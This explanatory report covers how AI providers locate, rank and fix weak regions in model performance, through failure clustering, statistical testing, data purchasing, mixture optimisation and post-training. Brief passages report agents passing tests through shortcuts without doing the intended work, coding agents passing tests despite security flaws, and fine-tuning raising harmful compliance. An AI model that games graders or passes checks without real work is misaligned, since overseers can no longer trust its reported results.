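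Even a perfect common factor would not imply even performance. Epoch AI converts its index of general capability into expected benchmark scores with S-shaped curves. Suppose two task regions follow identical curves, except that the weak region's curve lies 20 index points further along, and nothing but general capability affects either of them:

| General capability | Score in strong region | Score in weak region | Gap in points | Weak error ÷ strong error |
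|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 27% | 5% | 22 | 1.3 |
| 130 | 73% | 27% | 46 | 2.7 |
| 150 | 95% | 73% | 22 | 5.7 |
| 170 | 99% | 95% | 4 | 7.1 |

The absolute gap doubles and then almost disappears, while the ratio of errors keeps rising. A provider could see the gap widening at 130 and conclude that scale was not helping the weak region, even though that region was about to improve quickly.

Factor analysis is also limited to what the benchmarks test. A weak region that no benchmark includes can't lower the correlation between benchmarks, however badly models do there. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one 2023 study found three factors behind language models' abilities, while another that year found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that don't cover all the relevant abilities.

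### Photographs from around the world

Computer vision offers an older example of progress that a standard test overstated. Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, compared results on standard image benchmarks with results on two large collections of photographs from around the world. As models got better at ImageNet, the best-known test of object recognition, they improved 2.5 times as much on the standard benchmarks as on the global photographs. The best models also widened disparities between regions nearly threefold.

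Models improved on standard benchmarks and also on the global photographs. But a provider watching only the standard score would have overestimated how much users in badly served places had gained. Richards and colleagues found that more representative or carefully selected data showed promise for reducing the disparities, which suggests that the disparities came at least partly from the training images.

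Current models learn from far more images and from text, so the same threefold widening may not apply to them. There is much less evidence on how newer models perform by region than on their overall ability. Kelly and colleagues' exam shows that visual perception is still a weak area in 2026, but it does not show whether geographic gaps have closed.

### Agents that do AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how well the company's coding agents do the work of its own researchers. OpenAI estimated that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded without human help at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems. For writing the code that runs and serves models, the estimate was 25%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents failed about 3.6 times as often at writing this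 code as at monitoring training runs. Both figures cover a single period, so they don't show whether the gap is closing.

OpenAI did publish a trend for tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a person would need:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Gap in points | 10 | 11 |
| Failure on longer tasks ÷ failure on shorter | 1.13 | 1.20 |
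| Success on shorter tasks ÷ success on longer | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Agents improved greatly on both. Whether their performance became more even depends on the row, since the gap in points hardly changed, the ratio of failures rose a little, and the ratio of successes fell a lot.

We can't credit the improvement to general scale-up alone either. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly during 2026, but its post-training and the software around its agents changed too. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, agents would have succeeded more often even if the models hadn't improved.

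The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers still criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". In the cases OpenAI sampled, the researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. So research judgment may be a weak region that is already shrinking. The Rundown AI also reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, though those gains may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

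### Whether to wait for scale

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers fund progress on all of them. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its Claude models of that time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI takes as a little evidence for the contingent world. Heavy spending on specialised training data also supports that view, though such training might generalise well.

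The distinction matters because much of the apparent effect of scale could come from many targeted fixes combined. Researchers can't separate the two by comparing commercial models, since their makers change the data, training methods and size together. Held and colleagues came closer by keeping each collection of text fixed and changing only the compute. Their results fit neither world completely. The humanities caught up without special effort, as expected in the deep world, but some varieties of English fell further behind.

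The evidence suggests that weakness is structural in regions that are rare in the training data, while regions that share most of what they need with well-covered ones are more likely to improve with general scale-up. A model can use much of the same knowledge of language and argument for history as for biology. It has fewer sources for Nigerian usage, Pashto grammar or rare facts, and a provider may do better to supply rare facts by retrieval. Scale-up will probably reduce absolute error in both kinds of region, but the weak region's share of the remaining failures may still rise.

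Before paying for a large run, a provider can estimate which case it faces by training a series of small models on its intended data, measuring the loss in each region and comparing the slopes. This will miss the effects of post-training, which Held and colleagues leave to future work, and the trend may not hold at full size. Comparing slopes is still better than ranking regions by their current error.

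For example, suppose the error rate in region A is 40% and falls as effective compute grows, with an exponent of 0.15, while the rate in region B is 35% and falls with an exponent of 0.05. If the growth rates given earlier for compute and methods apply here, effective compute will grow about 15-fold a year. After two years, the error rate will be about 18% in A and 27% in B. Averaged over the two years, the model will fail on about 27% of tasks in A and 31% in B. If the two regions receive equal numbers of tasks and a fix would remove the same fraction of errors in either, the provider should fix B first, even though A is worse today.

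## How failure clusters are found and ranked

To compare regions in this way, a provider needs a list of them, which it usually has to build from logs that don't show which answers were wrong. It samples outputs, grades them, groups the failures and names each group. It then checks the groups on fresh data and estimates how many tasks each one affects and what a fix would cost.

### Collecting and grading outputs

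User complaints are the easiest way to find failures, but few users give feedback. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, found ratings on fewer than 2% of the reports that two research tools produced. In the hospital system that *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) examines, 1.6% of users gave explicit feedback.

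The provider therefore has to draw its own sample. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends varying the sample by task type, outcome, model version and duration, because a narrow sample would reveal only what the current evaluation already detects. It also notes that nobody has tested the common advice to start with at least 100 transcripts. That number may be enough to find common faults, but 100 random requests have a 90% chance of missing a region that receives 0.1% of traffic.

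Next, a person, a program or another model grades each output. Graders need checking too. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had AI build tests for agents. An automatic check rejected 349 of the 1,451 drafts because the reference solution failed or an agent that did nothing passed. A model then reviewed the rest and rejected another 638. The most common fault, found in 565 drafts, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. A provider's established tests should be better than these first drafts, but a faulty grader can hide a real cluster or create a false one.

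### Grouping by similarity

Most grouping methods use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the content of items, with similar items getting similar lists. An early example, *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), looked for groups of images, chest X-rays and brain recordings on which models performed poorly. In one known case of this kind, models detected collapsed lungs partly from the chest drains used to treat them, so they missed untreated patients.

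Domino first embeds each item in a space that also contains text. It then fits a statistical model that assigns items to groups. For an item with embedding z, correct label y and predicted label ŷ, the fit to group s is

P(s) · P(z|s) · [P(y|s) · P(ŷ|s)]^γ.

With a larger γ, Domino groups items more by the kind of error they share and less by how closely they resemble each other. To name a group, it averages the embeddings of the group's items, subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the difference.

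Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases where they already knew the weak group. Domino found the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%. The researchers warned that such tools could give users a false sense of security, which is reasonable given that Domino missed nearly two thirds of the groups.

### EvalTree

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups all the questions in a language-model benchmark, including those the model answered correctly. A provider can therefore calculate an error rate for each group, which it couldn't do from the failures alone.

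EvalTree builds a *capability tree* in four stages:

1. A language model reads each question and its solution and writes a phrase describing the skill required.
2. A second model turns each phrase into an embedding.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into between two and ten groups, choosing the number that separates them best, and then divides each group again in the same way.
4. A language model names each group by summarising the skills of the groups below it.

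The finished tree runs from broad subjects down to single questions. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of questions right in a group on counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% in a group on geometric relationships that require trigonometry.

EvalTree finds weak groups by comparing the model's accuracy on each group of questions with a threshold τ that the user chooses. A binomial test gives the probability that a model with a true accuracy of τ would do this badly by chance, and the group counts as weak if that probability is below 5%. EvalTree reports the group only if every subgroup with at least 20 questions also counts as weak. Otherwise it searches the subgroups, so that it doesn't report all of algebra as weak when the problem is in one part of it.

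In small groups, the test can detect only severe weaknesses. With τ at 40%, a group of 100 questions counts as weak if the model gets 31 or fewer right, but a group of 20 counts only if it gets three or fewer right. A group of five can never count as weak, because a model with 40% accuracy would get all five wrong by chance about 8% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues also simulated a model with ten known weaknesses, each of which cut its chance of answering a question correctly from 70% to 14%. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how closely the questions in its reported weak areas matched those in the known ones. EvalTree scored 0.75. Asking a language model to compare 50 failures with 50 successes scored 0.64, and sorting questions into a single layer of categories scored 0.52. Weaknesses in actual models are often milder than these and presumably harder to find.

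The more useful test for a provider is whether the list of weaknesses leads to better training. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write and answer 128 new problems for each way of choosing data, then used them to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model. Problems aimed at EvalTree's nine weaknesses raised accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as problems written for mathematical reasoning in general. Variety alone doesn't explain the difference, because the two rival methods also supplied nine weaknesses each and produced smaller gains. EvalTree's problems raised accuracy slightly more than questions taken directly from the benchmark. EvalTree also came first on a data-science coding benchmark with a different model.

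This is good evidence that finding weaknesses precisely can make a small training set more useful. It is weaker evidence of how much a current commercial model would benefit, since 128 problems is very little data and both models were small.

A weak group can also reflect a problem with the grading. EvalTree found a group of Chatbot Arena requests on which GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. A provider that treated this as a weakness in communication might have trained its model to be less safe.

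### Failures in agent transcripts

Agents' failures are harder to diagnose because agents may take hundreds of steps, and the same failure can have different causes. A missing report might mean that the agent never did the calculation, or that it did it but didn't save the file.

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a way to handle large volumes while limiting how much a language model has to read. It embeds and clusters every step, and the model reads only a small sample from each cluster to name it. Engineers can then search the full text for, say, an error message. Dar acknowledges that long blocks of irrelevant code can distort the clusters and that old categories may not suit new behaviour.

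Huang and colleagues use more computation to group failures by cause. For each failed run, a language model describes the mistake, the condition that triggered it and a possible correction. The system links failures with similar descriptions and uses another model to judge uncertain pairs. It then splits any group whose members are not clearly more similar to each other than to outsiders. Without this last step, chains of loosely related pairs merged 650 of 961 failures into one group, and agreement with a model's judgments on new failures fell from 91.8% to 78.0%.

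The system also tests whether a proposed cause is real by building "sibling" tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the subject or file format. Of the 94 explanations tested on at least three siblings, the failure never recurred for 48, recurred occasionally for 26, and recurred in at least two thirds of the siblings for 20. A provider that acted on every plausible explanation would have wasted much of its effort. But a test with only three siblings can miss a real problem, since an error that appears in 30% of such tasks has a 34% chance of appearing in none of the three.

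Precise groups also tend to be small. The full collection of 1,244 failures formed 565 groups, with about two failures each on average and 15 in the largest. Such groups can help an engineer understand a bug, but most are too small for estimating how often it occurs. A provider may therefore need narrow groups for diagnosis and broader ones for setting budgets.

The groups also depend on the embedding model. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) compared two embedding models on examples from a contest for industrial agents. Their lists of the 25 most central examples shared only 6 in one track and 11 in the other, though chance alone would give about one. A provider should be wary of a cluster that disappears when the embedding model changes.

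Borrowing a list of failure categories from another domain may not help much. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) had models derive lists for six domains, and any two lists shared an average of only 14% of their combined categories. Their system accepts a list once four AI annotators apply it consistently to new transcripts. Cemri and colleagues point out that consistency doesn't show the categories are correct, so they also compared them with experts' labels.

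### What a small sample can show

If a region receives 0.1% of traffic, 100,000 requests will contain about 100 from it. Suppose 30 of those fail. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.09,

so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 39%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 900 cases, or 900,000 requests.

This formula becomes unreliable with fewer cases, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it below a few hundred data points. If the provider has ten cases and none fails, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, allows for an error rate of up to 28%.

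A provider can reduce grading by using a classifier to pick out requests from the region, but the classifier has to be very accurate. Suppose 100 of about 100,000 requests belong to the region. If the classifier finds all 100 but wrongly includes 1% of the others, it will return about 1,100 requests, and only 9% of them will belong. If the error rate is 30% inside the region and 5% outside, the selected requests will fail about 7% of the time, so the region will look only slightly worse than the rest.

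### False clusters

Searching many groups makes it likely that some will look weak by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) puts the figure above 99% for 100 tests.

If 50 of 2,000 groups are truly weak, a test that detects 80% of the weak groups and wrongly flags 5% of the others will find 40 real clusters and about 98 false ones, so 71% of the list will be wrong.

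One remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each group would then need a p-value (the probability of a result at least this bad by chance) below 0.000025, a threshold that would miss many small clusters. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead limits the expected share of false alarms on the list to q, a level the provider chooses. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times q/m, and lists that group and all those before it. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compared both methods with α-investing, which can benefit from testing the most likely problems first.

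EvalTree does not correct for multiple tests. Zeng and colleagues suggest allowing for them when choosing the accuracy threshold, τ. They also checked the results on new questions, and accuracy on those that fell into weak groups was generally below τ, as expected.

Fresh data also correct for exaggerated error rates. If 1,000 groups of 20 requests all had a true error rate of 10%, about 11 would show 30% or more by luck. In a new sample, those 11 would average about 10%. A provider that skipped the second sample might make 11 useless fixes and then credit them with the later drop in errors.

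### The ranking rule

A provider that wants to prevent the most harm per dollar should rank clusters by

exposure × achievable error reduction × harm per failure ÷ cost.

Exposure here is the cluster's share of all users' tasks. The achievable reduction in errors matters more than the current error rate, because some failures are very hard to fix. The provider can estimate this reduction with a small trial, and should subtract any damage the fix does elsewhere.

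In this invented example, cluster A consists of badly formatted tables and cluster B of wrong totals on invoices in several currencies. The provider expects 100 million requests over the life of the fix:

| | A: tables | B: invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 2% | 0.1% |
| Error rate now | 20% | 30% |
| Error rate after the fix | 16% | 10% |
| Failures without the fix | 400,000 | 30,000 |
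| Failures prevented | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Harm per failure | $2 | $10 |
| Cost of the fix | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Harm prevented per dollar | $0.40 | $2.00 |

Cluster A causes 13 times as many failures as cluster B, but B should be fixed first. At these values, A isn't worth fixing because the fix costs more than the harm it prevents.

The order would stay the same even with a fairly large sampling error. If B's true error rate were 21% and the fix still brought it down to 10%, each dollar spent on the fix would prevent $1.10 of harm. The order is more sensitive to the estimate of harm, because the two clusters would tie if a wrong invoice cost the user only $2. Providers can measure error rates by grading more outputs, but they often have to guess at harm.

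### What the list omits

Many failures never produce a complaint. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it found failures in 63% of them. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those cases, and the failure was clearly visible in only 12%. Many of the conversations contained just one message, which left the user little chance to object, but the invisible share was still 50% in longer ones.

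When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models, failure rates fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most failures were still invisible. The second finding is much less informative than the first because the original users never saw the new answers.

Uneven reporting can distort the ranking. Among the ten most common uses, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often tell that something is broken. If programmers report one failure in 20 and students one in 200, programmers will produce ten times as many complaints about an equally common problem. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a system whose estimated quality was 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. One correction is to estimate quality separately for each kind of request, then weight each estimate by that kind's share of actual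 traffic. This corrects for differences between groups, but people within a group may still report failures more often than successes.

Graders miss failures too. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs of coding agents, including code that passed its tests despite security flaws. The tasks came from security datasets, so the rate in ordinary programming may be lower.

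A provider can estimate how many failures its grader misses by having experts check a random sample of passes. For example, if the grader fails 5,000 of 100,000 outputs and experts find 10 bad answers among 500 passes, the grader has probably missed about 1,900 failures. That would be over a quarter of all failures, although with such a small sample the number missed could plausibly be from 1,000 to 3,500.

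The hardest failures to count are those that would have occurred on tasks people no longer give to AI. In an experiment in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants offered an average of $0.27 for an AI tool after seeing it make one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found that errors did not significantly change usage among participants who felt that AI let them do more.

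Even moderate quitting can make a bad region look less important than it is. If a region fails 40% of the time and a quarter of failures lead the user to stop bringing that kind of task, only 35% of users will still bring it after ten attempts. A region that starts with 2% of traffic would then appear to have about 0.7%, and the ranking rule would give it about a third of the priority it should have. With a 5% failure rate, 88% of users would remain, so the logs understate exposure most where the system is worst. New users' requests in their first few sessions would give a better estimate of the original demand, though beginners may bring different tasks from experienced users.

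## Fixing weak regions through training

Once a provider has ranked its failure clusters, it can buy data from a weak region, change the mix of pretraining data, or train the model on graded tasks after pretraining. The evidence on buying data comes mostly from small image and text classifiers. These differ greatly from commercial LLMs, but researchers can retrain them hundreds of times and measure the effect of each extra batch of data.

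### Buying data for a weak group

A model learns about a group of users or tasks partly from that group's own data and partly from everyone else's. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, expressed this as a law for the error of group g:

error ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g.

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups. The first term shrinks only when the provider adds data from the group, while the second shrinks with data from any group. More data doesn't reduce the last term, δ_g. If σ_g is zero, the group needs no data of its own, and if τ_g is zero, other groups' data don't help it.

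Both kinds of group appeared in the experiments. For photographs of animals and vehicles, p was about 0.5 and τ_g about zero, so doubling a group's data cut its reducible error by roughly 30% and adding the other group's data had no effect. For reviews of history books, p was only 0.07, so doubling the group's own data would remove 5% of the first term. Doubling all the data would remove 23% of the second term.

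Suppose a provider can afford a fixed number of examples and wants the lowest average error. It should buy from each group until one more example would help the average equally in all of them. If u_g is the group's share of users and p is the same for every group, this gives

n_g ∝ (u_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)).

The second term of the law drops out because the total number of examples is fixed. The exponent is less than one, so if the groups are equally hard to learn, a small group should get more than its proportional share of the data.

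Take a group A with 10% of users and a group B with 90%. Let σ² be 10 and p be 0.5 for both, with the other terms at zero, and let the provider buy 10,000 examples:

| Share of examples from A | A's error | B's error | Average user's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (same as its share of users) | 31.6% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| 18.8% (lowest average) | 23.1% | 11.1% | 12.3% |
| 30% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
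| 50% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 14.1% |

The best allocation barely lowers the average error. But the average changes so little near its minimum that the provider can give group A 30% of the examples, cutting A's error by over 40%, and keep the same average as proportional buying. Group B's error rises by 1.5 points. Rolf and colleagues found the same pattern in several real datasets, where the groups' errors changed a good deal with the allocation while the average hardly moved.

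If A's examples cost four times as much as B's, the provider should divide each group's u_gσ_g² by its price per example before taking the power. With a budget worth 10,000 of B's examples, it would buy about 670 from A and 7,300 from B. Group A gets fewer examples than before but a larger share of the money, 27% instead of 19%.

*Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2020) describes a procedure for deciding how much data to buy for each group. It trains a model on data subsets of different sizes and fits a curve, loss = b·m^(−a), for each group, where m is the number of examples from that group. It then calculates which purchases would give the lowest total loss within the budget, with an adjustable penalty for groups whose loss is above average. After buying a batch, it fits the curves again, because data for one group can shift the curves of others.

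In one test with ten categories of clothing, each starting with 200 images, Slice Tuner spent 71% of a budget of 6,000 images on three categories and bought none for another. In a comparison with a budget of 3,000 images, buying the same number for every category lowered the loss from 0.472 to 0.355, and Slice Tuner lowered it to 0.341. Slice Tuner's improvement was only 12% larger, but it reduced the average gap between a category's loss and the overall loss by about twice as much.

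### When a group's own data do not help

Training on more data from a group does not always improve a model's performance on that group. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of fixed size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A model that looked for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether its training set contained only older patients or none. A model for skin lesions, however, was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training set included none from that source.

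Alloula and colleagues found that whether a group benefited correlated with how far apart the model placed the two groups in its internal representations. If the model already represents them alike, whatever it learns from one carries over to the other. They also proved a limited version of this result for the case where only the model's last layer changes. They found no consistent link with three more obvious warning signs: whether the group was rare in the original training data, whether the model did badly on it, and whether its labels were unbalanced.

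This could save a provider a lot of money, since measuring the distance between groups is much cheaper than buying data to see whether it helps. But all the tests used yes-or-no classification with fairly small models, and nobody has shown that the distance predicts the benefit for a large language model.

Small pilot purchases of data can be an unreliable guide to large ones. Rolf and colleagues fitted their law to 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres and used it to choose an allocation for a larger dataset. On average, this gave the worse-served genre a lower error than equal or proportional allocation did. But across ten random pilots, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82% for a dataset of 40,000 reviews, compared with 0.02% to 4% for a dataset of 5,000. A provider would do better to buy in stages, as Slice Tuner does, than to commit a large budget based on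 one pilot.

More data can also make a model worse. Nearly half of one collection of skin images came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. When Rolf and colleagues removed that study's images from the training data, the probability that the model ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one in images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

### Changing the training mixture

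A provider that already has the data can change how much weight each kind of data gets in training. An older approach, *worst-group optimisation*, trains the model to minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. In Rolf and colleagues' image experiments, this helped most when a group made up a tiny part of the training set, and the benefit shrank as the data became more balanced. Reweighting can therefore partly make up for missing data, but a good set of examples worked better.

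Worst-group optimisation has a weakness in language modelling because some text is inherently hard to predict. Training that always prioritised the text with the highest loss would focus on random identifiers and garbled tables. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by measuring *excess loss*, the amount by which a model's loss exceeds a reference model's on the same text. A high excess loss suggests that the text is learnable but the model has not learned it yet.

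DoReMi works as follows:

1. Train a small reference model on the original mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy. At each step, multiply the weight of each domain (a source of text, such as Wikipedia) by e raised to its excess loss, then rescale the weights to add up to one.
3. Average the weights over the whole of the proxy's training, and train the large model on that mixture.

If two domains start with weights of 50% each and have excess losses of 0.2 and 0.05, the first domain's weight rises to about 54% after one step and would reach 82% after ten if those losses stayed constant. In practice, the extra weight lowers the proxy's loss on that domain, which slows the rise.

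Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the training data mixture for a model with 8 billion. Choosing the mixture took 8% of the compute used to train the large model. The large model matched the accuracy of one trained on the original mixture in 2.6 times fewer steps, and its final accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher. The new mixture raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut that of ArXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model still improved on all 22 domains, including those that had lost most of their share.

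Giving a weak domain more weight is not always the best way to improve it. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text, and that it learns much of how to handle both from moderately predictable text.

However, DoReMi's weights are not very stable. A proxy model with a billion parameters favoured a different collection of web text. On another dataset with only eight domains, DoReMi did no better than equal weights in its first round and needed a second round to match hand-tuned weights. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) also finds that the weights can oscillate substantially during training, so getting stable weights may require going through much of the pretraining data.

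### Predicting the best mixture

More recent methods fit a formula to many small runs and then calculate the best mixture. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, proposed

L = E + 1/(Σ C_i h_i^γ_i) + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where h_i is domain i's share of the training text, N is the number of parameters and D the amount of text. The constants C_i and γ_i describe how useful each domain is for the kind of text the provider cares about. If only one domain mattered and its γ were 0.5, each halving of the mixture term would take four times the share, and the share can't go above 100%.

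In this formula, a larger model and more text reduce only the last two terms. The mixture term doesn't change, so general scale-up cannot make up for a bad mixture. Shukor and colleagues also tried a version in which mixture and scale interact, so the best mixture changes as the model grows. This version predicted losses slightly better on average, but for their multimodal models, mixtures from the two versions worked about equally well.

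They fitted the formula to language models with at most 1.4 billion parameters and used it to predict the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion. The average error ranged from 0.31% on one collection of web text to 4.45% on Wikipedia. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. On MMLU, an academic multiple-choice test, the model trained on a mixture optimised for a small set of high-quality text scored 37%. The model trained on the standard mixture scored 25%, the same as guessing. The two models scored within a few points of each other on several other benchmarks, and the standard mixture was ahead on one.

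The small runs took about four times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter run they were meant to improve. A provider would need fewer of them, since 10 to 20 different mixtures were enough for a good fit. Even the full set would add only 0.025% to the compute for a commercial run of 10²⁶ operations.

To apply such formulas to users, a provider has to decide how much weight to give each region. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) frames the problem as minimising a weighted sum of predicted losses across domains. The natural weight is exposure, perhaps multiplied by the harm of a failure, as in the ranking rule for clusters.

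Real training sets also keep changing, partly because people add data to fix problems. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe how they chose data mixtures for Olmo 3, an open family of language models. The number of small training runs they needed grew in proportion to the number of domains, and their rule of three runs per domain plus three gives 195 runs for 64 domains. Repeating this after each new dataset would take a lot of compute, so they kept the relative weights of the unchanged domains and recalculated only the rest.

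After five changes to the data, this shortcut kept 95% of the benefit of starting over and needed 74% fewer runs. It improved results on test tasks by 11.6% over a mixture that weighted each domain by its size. The best mixture found this way reached the same performance in about a third of the training steps. The shortcut works less well when the old and new data affect the same tasks, which is likely when someone adds data to fix a particular weakness.

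### When there is not enough data

Regions that need more weight often have little text, so the model has to train on the same text repeatedly. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained over 2,000 models on mixtures of scarce and plentiful data. If the scarce data make up a share h of all D training tokens and contain T distinct tokens, the model trains on each of those T tokens r = hD/T times.

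An earlier rule of thumb was to stop at about four repetitions, but it came from models that read only the repeated data. When Sedova and colleagues mixed in fresh text of other kinds, repeating the scarce data 15 to 20 times could still be best. They estimate what the repetitions are worth by treating T tokens seen r times as equivalent to

T · [1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁))]

fresh tokens. If r₁ is 10, four passes are worth 3.6 passes' worth of new text, 16 are worth 8.8 and 40 are worth 10.8. However often the model repeats the text, the value never exceeds 11 passes.

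The right share of the mixture therefore depends on the size of the run. With 50 million tokens of German, a model with 101 million parameters did best when German made up 9.5% of its training text, while one with 539 million parameters did best at 1.9%. The larger model was trained on about five times as much text, so both runs repeated the German roughly 20 times. A provider that used the small run's percentage in the large run would repeat the German about 100 times.

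Training on slightly worse data can be better than repeating the best data again. When Sedova and colleagues trained on only the top 1% of web pages by quality, the loss on high-quality text was 2.80 after 30 billion tokens. With the next-best pages, from the 90th to the 99th percentile, it was 2.33, because there were many more of them.

Forecasts of the best mixture are still rough. At the median, a provider following Sedova and colleagues' formula would waste 26% of its training tokens compared with the best mixture they found by experiment, and 88% if it followed a formula that ignores repetition. The loss changes little near the best number of repetitions, so a moderate mistake in that number raises it only slightly.

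### Practising on graded tasks

A new mixture takes effect only when the provider next pretrains a model or continues an old run. Post-training is quicker and lets a provider work on skills for which no good text exists. The provider builds an *environment*, a program that presents a task, lets the model act and grades the result. For a coding task, this might be a copy of a software project with a known bug and a set of tests. The model makes several attempts, and training rewards those graded above average.

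How well this training works depends heavily on the grader. If a grader accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, a model that succeeds half the time gets about 2% of its rewards for mistakes, which probably does little damage. A model that succeeds 1% of the time gets about two thirds of its rewards for mistakes, and it learns mainly to produce wrong answers that the grader accepts. Weak regions therefore need the most accurate graders, but they are often weak because nobody has a good grader for them.

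Mathematics and programming gain the most because they have good graders and a training environment can reproduce much of the actual work. Lee uses robotics to show why reproducing the work matters. The company Figure simulated years' worth of walking in a few hours, and its robot could then walk without further changes. Hammering a nail is harder to learn this way because the simulation has to reproduce the forces between hand and hammer, and a small inaccuracy can teach the robot a grip that fails in reality. Engineers call the difference between simulation and reality the *sim-to-real gap*.

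GPT-4o and o3, compared earlier, have similar pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, which shows how much post-training can add. OpenAI trained o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. On the illustrative curve used earlier to convert capability scores into test scores, a 22-point gain would raise a region's test score from 27% to about 77%.

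The comparison is limited evidence about targeted fixes, because o3 also spends more computation on each answer and its training covered many subjects, so much of the gain came from a general improvement. The same caution applies to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which finds that faster progress roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

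### Training specialists and merging them

When one model is trained on many kinds of graded task at once, progress in one can interfere with another. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described a way around this in its report on DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025). It trained separate copies of a single pretrained model to specialise in six areas, including mathematics, programming and searching the web. Each specialist then produced examples in its own area, and DeepSeek trained the final model on all of these examples. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*.

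DeepSeek found that the combined model was only slightly worse than the specialists in their own areas, and that a further round of reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap. In that last round, DeepSeek trained the model on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together, because training on them one after another tends to make a model forget the earlier ones. DeepSeek reported that post-training cost more than 10% as much as pretraining.

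Xiaomi's technical report on MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) describes a variation in which the final model writes its own answers and the specialists score them token by token. This corrects the mistakes the final model makes, which might never appear in a specialist's polished examples.

For a provider with many weak regions, the main attraction is that separate teams can work on separate regions and replace one specialist without retraining the others. But the provider still has to merge the specialists again afterwards, and the final model has to hold all of the skills at once. DeepSeek's six areas are also very broad, so its results don't show that the method would work for hundreds of narrow failure clusters.

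### Forgetting and regressions

Any further training, even on harmless data, can damage what a model already does well. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary set of instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. In Slice Tuner's tests with photographs of faces, adding only pictures of white men raised the loss for most other groups. White women were the exception, probably because their pictures were the most similar to the added ones.

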